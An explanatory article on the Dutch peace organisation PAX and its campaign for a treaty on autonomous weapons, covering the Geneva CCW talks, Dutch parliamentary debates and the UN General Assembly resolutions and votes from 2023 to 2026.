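# PAX and the UN General Assembly Resolutions on Autonomous Weapons

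## PAX, autonomous weapons and the two UN forums

PAX is a peace organisation in Utrecht, the Netherlands. It wants states to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets on their own once a person has activated them. States have discussed these weapons in two UN forums. Since 2014 they have met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Since 2023 the General Assembly in New York has also passed resolutions on the subject. Neither forum has produced a treaty on autonomous weapons.

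### PAX and the coalition it helped to found

PAX's work mostly concerns civilians in war zones such as South Sudan, Iraq and the Palestinian territories, but it also includes disarmament. In its *Annual report 2024* (2026), PAX calls itself the largest organisation of its kind in the Netherlands and says that the end of some subsidies would leave it with less than half its previous resources from January 2026.

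PAX published its first work on autonomous weapons, *Does unmanned make unacceptable?*, in May 2011 under its old name, IKV Pax Christi. (Pax Christi International is a different organisation.) The publication dealt with drones and robots together and with the ethical and legal questions they raise. PAX then helped found Stop Killer Robots, the coalition of non-governmental organisations that campaigns for a treaty.

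Sources date the coalition's founding to either 2012 or 2013. PAX's current programme page, *Killer Robots*, gives 2013, and its Dutch policy brief, *Killer robots* (2016), gives April 2013. The coalition's own timeline, Stop Killer Robots' *The story so far*, starts in 2012, when people from seven organisations met in New York and agreed to form a campaign. They launched it in London in 2013 with a conference, a press briefing and an event in parliament. PAX is most likely counting from the launch and the coalition from the agreement. By 2024 the coalition had more than 250 member organisations in over 70 countries.

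PAX has attended the Geneva talks since they began in 2014. That year *Deadly Decisions* (Ekelhof and Struyk, 2014), written for PAX, set out eight objections to killer robots. PAX later published research on the companies involved, including *Slippery Slope* (2019) on arms makers and *Don't be Evil* (2019) on technology firms.

PAX's own positions can be hard to distinguish from those of the Stop Killer Robots coalition. In *Machines should not decide on life and death* (2025), PAX told states in its own name to start negotiating a treaty after more than ten years of discussion. Roos Boer, a PAX employee, made the detailed comments on the Geneva draft that week, but she was speaking for the coalition.

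PAX's own record in New York is more limited. PAX (2025) reports that it has worked at the General Assembly's disarmament committee for more than a decade, including on autonomous weapons. But the two civil society statements it coordinated there in October 2025 were about armed drones and about the environment in war. Its list of UN lobbying for 2024 has no entry on autonomous weapons either, although it helped stage a civil society forum on them in Vienna that April. PAX may have done some of its work on the resolutions through the coalition, which would leave few records under its own name.

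### What makes a weapon autonomous

PAX defines autonomous weapons as systems that detect a target and apply force to it based on sensor inputs rather than direct human inputs. For some time after a person activates the weapon, it can attack without anyone approving that attack, so the user does not know exactly where or when it will strike.

A loitering munition is a small drone with an explosive charge that searches an area after launch and then dives into a target. Russia reportedly used one model, the KUB-BLA, in Ukraine in 2022. An operator can steer the KUB-BLA by video link and choose what it hits, but it reportedly also has an onboard guidance system. If that system matches sensor data to a stored target profile, such as the outline of a tank, and the munition dives without a person's approval, it is functioning as an autonomous weapon, as Stop Killer Robots points out. A treaty cannot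 simply list the forbidden models, partly because the hardware is the same in both modes.

States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. The Dutch government long used one that covered only weapons a human can no longer stop once the attack is under way. PAX objected to this in *Waarom een verdrag voor autonome wapens noodzakelijk is* (2023) ("Why a treaty on autonomous weapons is necessary"), a brief for Dutch politicians that it wrote before December 2021, despite the 2023 date. It argued that the ability to intervene can be one means of keeping control, so it does not belong in the definition. Under the Dutch wording, a weapon with an abort button would fall outside the rules, however little its user understood about what it was going to hit. PAX preferred the definition of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which covers any weapon that can select and attack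 targets without human intervention.

PAX opposes autonomy without "meaningful human control", by which it means that users can predict a weapon's effects well enough to judge them legally and morally, and can answer for them. Its ethical objection is that nobody should leave a decision about life and death to a machine. In the 2016 brief, PAX called this the outsourcing of morality and said it injures the dignity of the people under attack, the soldiers, and those in whose name the soldiers act. Its legal objection is that such weapons cannot meet the requirements of the law of war, and that it is unclear who is responsible when one of them breaks it. On security, PAX expects that governments will go to war more readily if they don't have to send troops, that an arms race will follow, that the weapons will spread to armed groups as well as states, and that they may start or escalate a conflict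 nobody intended.

PAX gives the most weight to the ethical objection, the one that better technology cannot answer. In 2016 PAX wrote that most experts thought it unrealistic to expect these weapons to comply with the law of war. Forecasts about technology become outdated quickly, but PAX added that even a weapon that did comply should not make the decision to kill.

Two bodies that advise the Dutch government, one on international affairs and one on international law, also expected autonomous weapons to lower the threshold for using force. They still concluded that the Dutch armed forces need partly autonomous weapons, because these are generally more precise, faster and safer, and because a human reacts too slowly to stop a hypersonic missile. Ministers summarised this advice in a June 2022 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de ministers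 van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie*, 2022).

### Consensus in Geneva, votes in New York

The CCW had 128 states parties in 2025. They decide by consensus, meaning that a proposal passes without a vote if no party objects. One state can therefore block a decision that the other 127 support. The rule also affects texts before anyone objects, because drafters remove whatever a party might refuse. As an example, PAX says that most states had accepted the term "meaningful human control", but a few used the consensus rule to weaken it to "human-machine interaction".

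The detailed discussion takes place in a Group of Governmental Experts, which the parties set up in 2016. Its first meeting, planned for August 2017, did not take place for lack of money. According to the *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the group's members have had to agree by consensus since 2023 on the building blocks of a possible instrument, "without prejudging its nature". States may therefore work out what rules could contain without having agreed that the result will be a treaty.

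To get from there to law, the parties would have to adopt a negotiating mandate, a formal decision to begin drafting, and then agree on the text of a new protocol to the CCW, as they did in 1995 for blinding lasers. Both decisions require consensus. The protocol would then bind only the states that formally accepted it.

The General Assembly has 193 members with one vote each. Its work on weapons begins in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security and meets for about five weeks in October and November. Every member state has a seat there. One or more states submit a draft resolution, delegations negotiate the wording, and the committee votes. The draft becomes a resolution only if the full Assembly then adopts it in a second vote, usually in December. If the draft would cost money, the budget committee examines the cost before that second vote. The first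 text on autonomous weapons passed the First Committee on 1 November 2023 as draft L.56 and became resolution 78/241 the following month.

The General Assembly adopts most resolutions by a simple majority, though the UN Charter requires two thirds for important questions. Abstentions do not count, and no state has a veto. This makes resolutions easier to adopt, but those on weapons are only recommendations. The Assembly can use them to ask the Secretary-General for a report or call a meeting, but it cannot oblige any state to give up a weapon.

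The General Assembly can convene a conference to negotiate a treaty, as it did for the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons. That treaty binds the states that ratified it, and no nuclear-armed state has. A protocol from Geneva and a treaty from New York would both bind only the states that chose to join. But a state that opposes any treaty can keep the others from starting negotiations in Geneva, while in New York it can only vote against them and stay away.

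### Lobbying in The Hague

PAX has argued with the Dutch government about autonomous weapons since at least 2015. That year, two advisory bodies concluded that growing autonomy in weapons was not yet a problem and proposed reviewing the issue in five years. The cabinet endorsed their report in March 2016, and PAX responded with a brief a month later.

That dispute was mainly about when in an attack a human has to be in control. Ministers thought it was enough for people to choose the weapon and set the kind of target, the area and the time beforehand. PAX replied that this made the idea of control meaningless, because the situation can change between launch and strike. A tank that was a lawful target may drive into a populated area, civilians may flee towards it, or enemy soldiers may surrender when nobody can call the weapon back. PAX also asked who would decide how wide the limits are,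 such as whether the weapon may search for targets in one street or across a country, and for an hour or a month. It wanted a human to be in control when a target is selected and attacked. Its later brief is more flexible, and accepts that earlier choices, even at the design stage, can contribute to control as long as they help people control the effects of an attack.

In April 2019, *Motie van het lid Koopmans c.s* (Koopmans, Van Helvert and colleagues, 2019) asked the government to press, together with like-minded countries, for a treaty or other binding international rules. The lower house adopted the motion on 14 May with the support of all parties but one. PAX said it was excited, and described the motion as a call for binding rules on new weapons technologies, "including autonomous weapons or killer robots".

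That was a generous reading, because the motion concerns "new potential weapons of mass destruction" and does not name autonomous weapons. Its sponsors had in mind weapons that are cheap, easy to make and able to kill on an unprecedented scale. Swarms of armed drones might fit that description, but a single munition hunting a single tank hardly does. The government could therefore satisfy the motion without doing what PAX hoped for. In June 2023 ministers told parliament, in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2023), that they had carried out the motion by holding REAIM, a conference in The Hague on responsible military uses of AI. REAIM produced no binding rules.

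In a brief before the CCW's December 2021 Review Conference, PAX asked the Dutch government to work actively for a treaty that guarantees meaningful human control and, if the CCW could not deliver one, to start another process with like-minded states. It also asked the government to turn meaningful human control into concrete measures and to adopt a definition in line with the Red Cross's. Much of the argument appealed to Dutch self-interest. PAX wrote that any military advantage would be temporary and that others could use the same weapons against Dutch soldiers and civilians.

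Some members of parliament wanted much the same. On 13 December 2021, the day the Review Conference opened, Van Ginneken, Belhaj and colleagues (2021), in *Motie van het lid Van Ginneken c.s*, asked the government to argue there for a protocol or a separate treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. The cabinet partly agreed. The Netherlands had long been among the countries that wanted only to clarify existing law, but in a letter of June 2022 the cabinet undertook to seek a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Ministers wanted a careful definition so that the ban would not cover the Goalkeeper and Patriot air-defence systems, which they considered important to national security. They also stayed with the CCW, because all the relevant military powers take part in it and a treaty without them might have little effect.

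Parliament returned to the choice of forum on 22 December 2022, when Jasper van Dijk and a colleague proposed a motion for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, "if necessary outside the CCW". PAX had asked for the same thing, but the Tweede Kamer's *Autonome wapens* records no mention of PAX in the short debate. Foreign minister Wopke Hoekstra advised members to reject the motion, saying that a ban on *all* autonomous weapons was unwise and, for the moment, not feasible. But the motion asked only for the narrower ban on fully autonomous weapons that the cabinet had accepted six months before. It also raised the new question of whether to leave Geneva if the talks there failed, and Hoekstra responded to that only by referring back to an earlier debate.

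By 2025 the Dutch government, which PAX had asked to look beyond Geneva, was chairing the Group of Governmental Experts' talks there. Its statement to the First Committee that autumn, *UNGA 1C80*, called for "clear and technology-agnostic measures" wherever existing law does not suffice, and praised the CCW's parties for their constructive involvement.

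## What PAX wants a treaty to say

PAX wants a two-tier treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. It set out this position in a one-page reply to the UN Secretary-General, dated 23 May 2024. Resolution 78/241 had asked him to collect views on autonomous weapons, and he published them that July in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024).

Kayser and Pletsch had already described such a treaty at greater length for PAX in *Increasing complexity* (2023), crediting discussions within both PAX and the coalition. Stop Killer Robots' *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) closely resembles PAX's reply, so most of these ideas belong to the coalition as much as to PAX.

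### The test of human control

PAX's proposal is based on meaningful human control, the requirement that users can predict and judge a weapon's effects and answer for them. To answer for an attack, the user must be able to explain afterwards what the weapon did and what part people played. "The user" here means several people. Kayser and Pletsch point out that intelligence officers, legal advisers, commanders and operators all make some of the decisions, and want the rules to cover each of these roles.

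PAX derives three duties from this test. Users should understand how the weapon works, including what will trigger it to use force, though they don't need an engineer's knowledge of it. They should also know the place where it will operate, including whether civilians or civilian buildings are there. And they should be able to limit how long the weapon operates, over what area, and against which types of target. Users still can't know exactly when and where it will strike, but a short time and a small area leave fewer possibilities.

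PAX gives no maximum duration or area. The limits are tight enough if the user can predict the weapon's effects, and that depends on the weapon and where it is used. Kayser and Pletsch note that air-defence guns such as the Goalkeeper have caused far less concern than newer weapons. A Goalkeeper stays in one place with its user nearby, and it fires at incoming projectiles, which are easy to define for a machine. PAX's test would probably allow the Goalkeeper, which should reassure the Dutch ministers who feared a ban would cover it.

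The 2023 report also suggests what the duties could mean for software. A treaty could ban "black-box" algorithms, which even their designers cannot fully understand, from detecting and attacking targets. It could also forbid weapons from learning during a mission. Kayser and Pletsch give the example of an algorithm meant to tell huskies from wolves, which had learned to look for snow because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. A weapon trained this way might do well in tests and then attack the wrong objects for reasons its user could not have foreseen. PAX's 2024 reply does not mention machine learning.

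### The two prohibitions

PAX wants a treaty to ban any autonomous weapon that cannot be used in line with the three duties. It also wants the treaty to ban all autonomous weapons that target people, for three reasons.

PAX argues that a weapon that reacts to a fixed pattern may attack a soldier who has become legally protected because he has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. It also considers it dehumanising to attack people because they match a simplified description stored in advance. Finally, biased algorithms could reinforce existing inequality. Kayser and Pletsch cite tests of facial recognition software in which the error rate reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women, against 0.8 per cent for white men.

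Better sensors and training data might weaken the arguments about legal status and bias, but not the argument that these weapons dehumanise people. Stop Killer Robots explicitly rejects weapons that target people, even when they are under meaningful human control, because they reduce people to objects. PAX's reply only implies this position, by listing the ban on such weapons separately.

The law on landmines has a precedent for this. Norwegian People's Aid and Mines Action Canada, which have worked on mines for decades, pointed out in their own reply to the Secretary-General that many states have banned anti-personnel mines but only regulate anti-vehicle mines. They take this as evidence that states already regard weapons set off by people as a separate problem.

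PAX's ban depends on what a weapon targets, so it would not protect a tank's crew from a weapon that targets tanks, even if nobody had approved the attack. This is consistent if the wrong lies in reducing people to sensor data, but it is harder to reconcile with PAX's broader principle that nobody should leave a decision about life and death to a machine.

### An illustration: 30 minutes over a fixed area

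Suppose an army unit launches a loitering munition to attack vehicles in a fixed area for 30 minutes. The user would have to know which sensor readings make it attack, and whether a bus or a tractor could produce them. "Vehicles" is probably too broad a target type, since Kayser and Pletsch want narrow target profiles and suggest limiting them to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. PAX would ban the weapon if the user could not narrow the target type, or could not find out what the software reacts to.

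If the munition reacts only to tanks and the area is a stretch of desert that the unit is observing, thirty minutes is probably short enough for the user to predict the effects, but it may not be on farmland near a village. Kayser and Pletsch mention civilians looking for scrap metal on a destroyed tank that the munition might still recognise as a target.

If the user changes the target type from tanks to people, PAX's ban applies everywhere, even in a desert where the only people are enemy soldiers. If the targets remain tanks but the area becomes a town, the munition isn't automatically banned, but using it there would breach the duties because the user is unlikely to know who will be standing next to a tank twenty minutes after launch. The munition itself could remain legal under PAX's wording, since the army could still use it properly in the desert. The coalition's wording is clearer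 on this point because it also prohibits systems whose "environment of use" makes control impossible. If the targets are people and the area is a town, the munition would be banned and its user would almost certainly breach the duties as well.

Even the desert case is open to dispute. Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by AWS* that the legal duty to verify a target concerns the actual person or object under attack. Nobody knows at launch which tank that will be, so the user cannot fully meet the duty then. On this view, someone or something still has to check the target later, and PAX's three duties do not clearly require that.

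### The coalition's response to the Geneva draft

On 3 September 2025 Roos Boer of PAX gave the Group of Governmental Experts the coalition's views on the Group's draft, known as the rolling text. Her statement, which PAX's *Machines mogen niet beslissen over leven en dood* (2025) includes in full, dealt with Box III, the part of the draft on human control. Box III uses the term "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The coalition did not object to the term, and Kayser and Pletsch had written that the definition matters more than the name.

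Boer welcomed much of Box III. States had included predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and both legal and ethical assessments. They had also included limits on target types, duration, area and scale, which correspond to PAX's third duty, and had recognised that upholding international law requires human control.

Her first objection was that the drafters had removed the general prohibition on using systems without such control. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the November 2024 version still had one. Without the prohibition, the text would require states to ensure control but would not make clear that they must give up a weapon that cannot be controlled.

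Boer also regretted that the new draft tied human control more explicitly to compliance with existing humanitarian law. The coalition wanted control to be a principle in its own right, "for drawing red lines to protect our humanity". The distinction matters most for a future weapon that complies with the law with little human involvement. If control is only a means of compliance, a state could argue that such a weapon needs no further human control. PAX had rejected that conclusion as early as 2016.

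The drafters had also added a paragraph that would limit "real-time machine learning" in selecting and attacking targets. Boer said that only limiting it would not stop users from losing understanding and control of the weapon. A weapon that keeps learning after launch can change what triggers an attack after the user has judged it acceptable. She ended by repeating the coalition's call for a ban on systems that target people.

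The drafters met few of these objections. The next version, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, would prohibit the use of a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL" (international humanitarian law). That is close to PAX's first prohibition, but it still depends on existing law. Under the text, a weapon could not "significantly" change its mission parameters, through machine learning or otherwise, without human intervention. The text still did not ban targeting people.

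The drafters had also deleted the wording on predictability and explainability that Boer had praised. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked for it to be restored and for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack human control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the group's final report of September 2026 as "significantly watered down".

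### The Dutch, US and Russian replies

Of these three governments, the Dutch came closest to PAX's position in their replies to the Secretary-General. They wanted a legally binding ban on autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, including those whose effects a human cannot reasonably predict and control. For other autonomous weapons, they suggested limits on time, area and targets. They had also replaced the definition PAX used to criticise with one close to the Red Cross's, which still covers weapons with merely nominal human input. But the Dutch list of possible bans mentions weapons designed to attack civilians, not weapons that target people in general, so a weapon that targets soldiers could be legal.

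The United States also supported a "two-tier approach", but meant something narrower by it. With six other states, it had proposed draft articles based on existing humanitarian law. They would rule out weapons that nobody could use lawfully and set out measures for using the others. By 2025 the articles had eleven sponsors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025). A state that supports two tiers therefore may not support PAX's version. In its reply, the United States also rejected the focus on control, saying that what matters is that machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators.

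Russia saw no convincing grounds for any new restrictions. Yet it agreed that humans should have control over these weapons and, much like PAX, suggested limiting their targets, operating time and area. Unlike PAX, Russia would leave the form of control to each state, and it said that the notion of "meaningful human control" only politicises the discussion. Its proposed definition also excludes "ammunition", which might exempt loitering munitions.

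The general treaty structure PAX proposes has wide support, but its ban on targeting people has much less. Automated Decision Research, the coalition's own research team, counted 58 replies from states and groups of states in its *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). Of these, 47 supported some form of prohibition or regulation, and 36 supported a standard of human control. Only 12 mentioned a ban on systems that target people. The International Committee of the Red Cross calls for such a ban in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*.

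### Objections to PAX's treaty

Some governments doubt that new rules are necessary. The United States and Russia consider existing humanitarian law a sufficient framework, and Canada said it was unclear what gaps a new treaty would fill. Australia added that existing law contains no express requirement of human control. Kayser and Pletsch answer that the law applies to humans, who must distinguish soldiers from civilians and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Humans can make these judgments only if they can predict what the weapon will do, so PAX reads the law as already presupposing human control.

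A critic could reply that a treaty would then add nothing. PAX answers that developers and armies are testing what is acceptable while no clear rules apply specifically to these weapons. That is a reason to spell out the control that the law already implies. The ban on targeting people goes further and would be new law. States negotiate treaties partly to create new rules, so Australia's point does not count against the ban.

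The United States also argued that no fixed level of human judgement suits every situation. PAX's test allows a Goalkeeper more freedom than a munition that roams over farmland, so this objection is weaker than it would be if PAX wanted a person to approve every shot. But the test's flexibility also makes it vague. PAX says that users must "sufficiently" predict the effects without saying how much uncertainty is too much, so a government could declare almost any weapon predictable enough.

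The hardest objection for PAX to answer is that autonomous weapons might save civilians. The United States wrote that weapons which select their own targets can be more precise and put civilians at less risk. Russia added that such weapons avoid mistakes caused by an operator's mental or physical state. Kayser and Pletsch accept that deep-learning algorithms are often very precise, but say that they fail unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions. Useful training data from wars is scarce, and enemies will try to deceive the sensors. In one test, marines escaped detection by hiding in boxes or doing somersaults.

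The ICRC adds that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought widespread devastation rather than better outcomes for civilians. That is a fair warning about manufacturers' promises, but the devastation may have more to do with how armies chose to fight than with autonomy.

PAX's treaty would still allow precise weapons whose effects the user can predict, so this objection mainly concerns the ban on targeting people. If a machine could one day tell a fighter from a civilian more reliably than a frightened soldier can, the ban might lead to more civilian deaths, and the only remaining argument for it would be human dignity.

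## What the General Assembly resolutions did, 2023 to 2026

The First Committee has adopted four resolutions on autonomous weapons, one each year since 2023. None of them contains the rules PAX wants, and none opened treaty negotiations. In the first, the General Assembly asked for a report. In the second, it set up two days of talks in New York, and in the third, it urged the parties to the CCW to complete their own work. The table gives the votes on these three in the order yes, no, abstain.

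| Resolution | First Committee | General Assembly | Voted no in the Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164-5-8 | 152-4-11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 79/62 (2024) | 161-3-13 | 166-3-15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 80/57 (2025) | 156-5-8 | 164-6-7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

### 2023: a request for views

Austria submitted the first draft with 42 other states, including the Netherlands. The draft asked Secretary-General António Guterres to collect the views of governments and others on the problems autonomous weapons raise and on the role of humans in the use of force, and to report back in 2024. It also put the subject on the following year's agenda, which gave supporters a chance to seek further action. The Stop Killer Robots coalition welcomed the committee vote as a step forward in *164 states vote against the machine at the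 UN General Assembly* (2023), but conceded that the text did "not go far enough to call for negotiations".

The draft won 164 votes in committee on 1 November but only 152 in the Assembly seven weeks later, mostly because fewer states voted. The totals in the United Nations' *First Committee list of draft proposals for the 78th session* (2023) show that 16 of the 193 members did not vote in committee, while 26 did not vote in the Assembly. A small rise in abstentions accounts for the rest of the drop.

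The date probably explains why so many states were missing. The Assembly dealt with most of the committee's texts on 4 December, and most of those that went to a vote gained support. It took up the text on autonomous weapons on 22 December, the last Friday before Christmas. The four other texts it considered that day, on subjects including nuclear verification and outer space, also lost between eight and twelve yes votes each.

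China, Iran, Israel and Türkiye were among the eleven states that abstained in the Assembly. Human Rights Watch noted that these four, along with India, which voted no, had been investing heavily in military AI. The United States voted for the resolution, although it saw no need for new law. A government could support the resolution's request for views without wanting a treaty.

### The Secretary-General's report

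Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) reports that the request drew 58 submissions from more than 73 countries, some of which replied jointly, and another 33 from the Red Cross and civil society groups. PAX's one-page reply was among the 33. Most of the government replies favoured some form of prohibition or regulation.

Guterres used the report to repeat his view that states should conclude a treaty by 2026, and he expressed concern that the Geneva talks were making too little progress towards one. He had set that deadline before the first resolution, most prominently in a joint appeal with the president of the Red Cross on 5 October 2023. But the Assembly's request for the report gave him an official document in which to restate it, alongside evidence that many governments wanted some kind of rule.

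### 2024: how the second text lost ambition

Campaigners wanted the next resolution, again led by Austria, to start work on a treaty, but it fell well short of that. In its statement to the CCW's annual meeting, *CCW Annual Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2024), the Stop Killer Robots coalition blamed a small number of states, most of them with an interest in developing the weapons. It said they had worked "to drastically lower the ambition of the resolution" and had kept a negotiating mandate out of it.

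The British organisation Article 36, a member of the coalition, gave a similar account. According to its *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* (2024), the New York talks lasted only two days because of a concerted push by states that opposed any discussion outside the CCW. Article 36 presumes that these states feared where longer talks might lead, since they could not veto the outcome in the General Assembly.

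Both accounts come from campaigners, and neither names the states. Alexander Kmentt, an Austrian diplomat who played a leading part in the negotiations, confirmed part of the result when he told Klare (2024), in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, that he regretted the two-day limit and the lack of a more explicit focus on drafting international rules. He still welcomed the new venue because he wanted the subject higher on the political agenda.

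The text's contents before the bargaining are less clear. Article 36 writes only that "some hoped for" a more formal step towards negotiations, so Austria's draft may never have included a mandate. Supporters may have given up on the mandate before anyone wrote it into a draft, and then lost a longer series of meetings, or a clearer purpose for them, in the bargaining.

The final wording of resolution 79/62 tied the New York talks closely to the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva. The talks had to support "the fulfilment of the mandate" of the group, take place after one of its meetings if possible, and include a briefing by its chair. The Assembly also called on the group to finish its work "preferably by the end of 2025", a year before its mandate ran out.

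This suited the states that wanted no rules, but also some governments that supported regulation and were keen to let the Geneva mandate end before starting anything else. They could vote for two days of talks that fed into the group's work, but might not have voted for a rival process.

The compromise also affected how the resolution described the Secretary-General's report. Klare notes that many of the replies the Secretary-General collected had expressed frustration with the experts' group. The resolution mentions a "broadly shared view" that states must address the problem with the utmost urgency, and adds "in particular through" that same group.

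The committee adopted the text on 5 November 2024 by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, and the Assembly adopted it on 2 December by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The increase again reflected higher turnout. A forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, attributes the five additional votes to Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada.

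Individual countries' votes changed more than the totals did. In the United Nations roll call, the United States voted yes, Mali switched from no to yes, and India switched from no to abstaining. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine all abstained, though none had in 2023. These countries are close to Russia or at war with it, and Article 36 suggests that fear of armed conflict had made some governments want to keep their military options open. If that is right, PAX's case is becoming harder to make in eastern Europe for reasons mostly unrelated to the wording of a resolution.

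### The New York consultations of May 2025

The talks took place at UN headquarters on 12 and 13 May 2025. Officials from 96 countries attended, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (2025), including at least two dozen from states outside the CCW. Roughly 65 UN members do not belong to the CCW, so more than a third of those states attended. The meeting gave them a rare chance to take part as equals, because in Geneva they can attend only as observers. Many Caribbean and Pacific countries also have no diplomats in Geneva.

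The programme, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, had separate sessions on legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions, and one on regional initiatives. That was broader than the agenda in Geneva, where discussion centres on humanitarian law and human control. Algeria said autonomous weapons challenge the right to life because they remove human judgement from decisions to kill. Austria, Costa Rica and others asked who would be legally responsible for an unlawful attack. Many states called for a treaty, and most of those wanted it to prohibit unpredictable weapons, a prohibition close to the first of the two bans PAX proposes.

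PAX's second proposed ban, on weapons that target people, came up at a lunchtime event that Austria held with Stop Killer Robots. Nicole van Rooijen also spoke for the coalition in the official programme, after a UN official introduced the Secretary-General's report.

It is unclear whether PAX itself took part. The disarmament office posted statements by several coalition members, including Amnesty International, Article 36 and Human Rights Watch, but none by PAX. However, it posted no list of participants, and an organisation can attend a UN meeting without submitting a statement. PAX staff may also have attended as part of the coalition's delegation.

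The meeting ended without a decision, as planned under the resolution. Russia later said the meeting had amounted to a limited number of states repeating well-known positions, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). Half the UN's members attended, so the complaint about numbers is weak, but the one about repetition is harder to dismiss. The states that spoke about human rights and responsibility were mostly ones that already wanted a treaty, and the format did not require their opponents to answer them.

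### 2025 and 2026: support for the Geneva talks

Austria and 30 co-sponsors submitted the third text in the autumn of 2025. Fifteen European states that had sponsored the first text did not sponsor this one, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. The Dutch may have stayed out because they were chairing the Geneva group. Some countries from outside Europe, such as Brazil and Colombia, had joined the sponsors.

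The new resolution provided for less work in New York than its predecessor. The Assembly did not order further consultations and only encouraged states "to conduct further exchanges", without saying where or how. Some of the language was also milder. In 2024 the Assembly had noted the Secretary-General's calls to "urgently conclude" negotiations on a treaty, but now it noted his calls to "commence" them and added his remark that the work in Geneva was moving in the right direction. The new text also dropped international criminal law, which the 2024 text had listed among the bodies of law that apply to autonomous weapons.

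Unlike the two earlier resolutions, the text mentioned negotiations in the part that asks states to act. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), the Assembly called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". But the paragraph assigned this task to the CCW, which decides by consensus.

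Russia objected, telling the committee that the paragraph prejudged the outcome of the Geneva talks and rewrote the group's mandate. The United Kingdom, speaking for 15 states including Australia, Canada, Japan and Poland, supported the call for the Geneva group to complete its work, but insisted that any negotiations take place within the CCW and not prejudge what kind of document would result. Both statements are in the automatic record kept by UN Transcripts. The British statement shows that resistance to a New York process extended well beyond the few states that voted no. Some of the same governments may have helped to limit the 2024 text, though their position a year later does not prove it.

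In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the Stop Killer Robots coalition called it "extremely disappointing" that the text did not launch negotiations, and regretted the lack of further consultations.

The committee vote on 6 November was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. On 1 December the Assembly adopted the text as resolution 80/57 by 164 to 6, with Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstaining. The most important change was that the United States voted no, after voting yes a year earlier. It also voted against two resolutions on other military uses of AI that day, so the change may reflect a broader shift in its policy rather than a response to the new wording on negotiations.

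States also voted separately on some paragraphs, and these results are more informative than the overall count. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists 138 votes for the paragraph on future negotiations in the Assembly, with 5 against and 14 abstentions. That is 26 fewer votes in favour than the whole resolution received, mostly because some twenty states skipped the paragraph votes. The paragraph noting that the weapons raise serious concerns is a better comparison, with 150 votes for and none against. About a dozen states were therefore willing to express concern but not to endorse even a distant prospect of negotiations.

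The fourth resolution passed the First Committee in the autumn of 2026. The Stop Killer Robots coalition's announcement, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, reports 163 votes in favour, seven more than in 2025 and one fewer than in 2023. Support in committee has hardly changed in four years.

### What the majorities were worth

In PAX's view, the 2024 resolution put additional pressure on states to conclude a treaty quickly. PAX seems to have said little else about the resolutions in its own name. It was the coalition that expressed disappointment with the 2024 and 2025 texts.

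The majorities may have been large because the resolutions asked for so little. The United States, for example, voted for the 2024 text while maintaining that existing law was sufficient, so its vote can hardly have been a vote for a treaty. Fewer states also want a treaty than vote for the resolutions. At the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026, 98 states backed a binding instrument, according to the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

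The gap between 98 and 163 somewhat overstates the point, because many UN members do not belong to the CCW and may not have been at the conference to add their names. Human Rights Watch put the number of countries in favour of negotiating a treaty at more than 120 in 2025, and 138 voted for the paragraph on future negotiations, so a majority of the UN's members probably does want a treaty. The resolutions never tested how many of them would vote to negotiate one in New York over the objections of the main military powers. The British statement suggests that a good number would not, including some that voted for the resolutions as they stood.

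The 2024 resolution did apply some pressure, since it referred to the utmost urgency and gave the Geneva group a target date. But a state could help the group finish its task and still refuse a treaty, so PAX reads a more specific aim into the resolution than its text supports.

The pressure also had little visible effect on the timetable. The Geneva group did not finish by the end of 2025, and the Assembly set no new date in the resolution it adopted that December. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that when the Review Conference met in November 2026, states agreed to more talks and left open whether any future rules would be binding. They will therefore miss the Secretary-General's 2026 deadline.

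## Where to negotiate, and what the Geneva talks produced

PAX blames the lack of a treaty mainly on the CCW's practice of deciding by consensus. On its programme page, PAX writes that most states see a need for new rules, but that this practice has let a small minority obstruct progress. It adds that this is why other forums, including the Human Rights Council and the General Assembly, are paying more attention to the subject.

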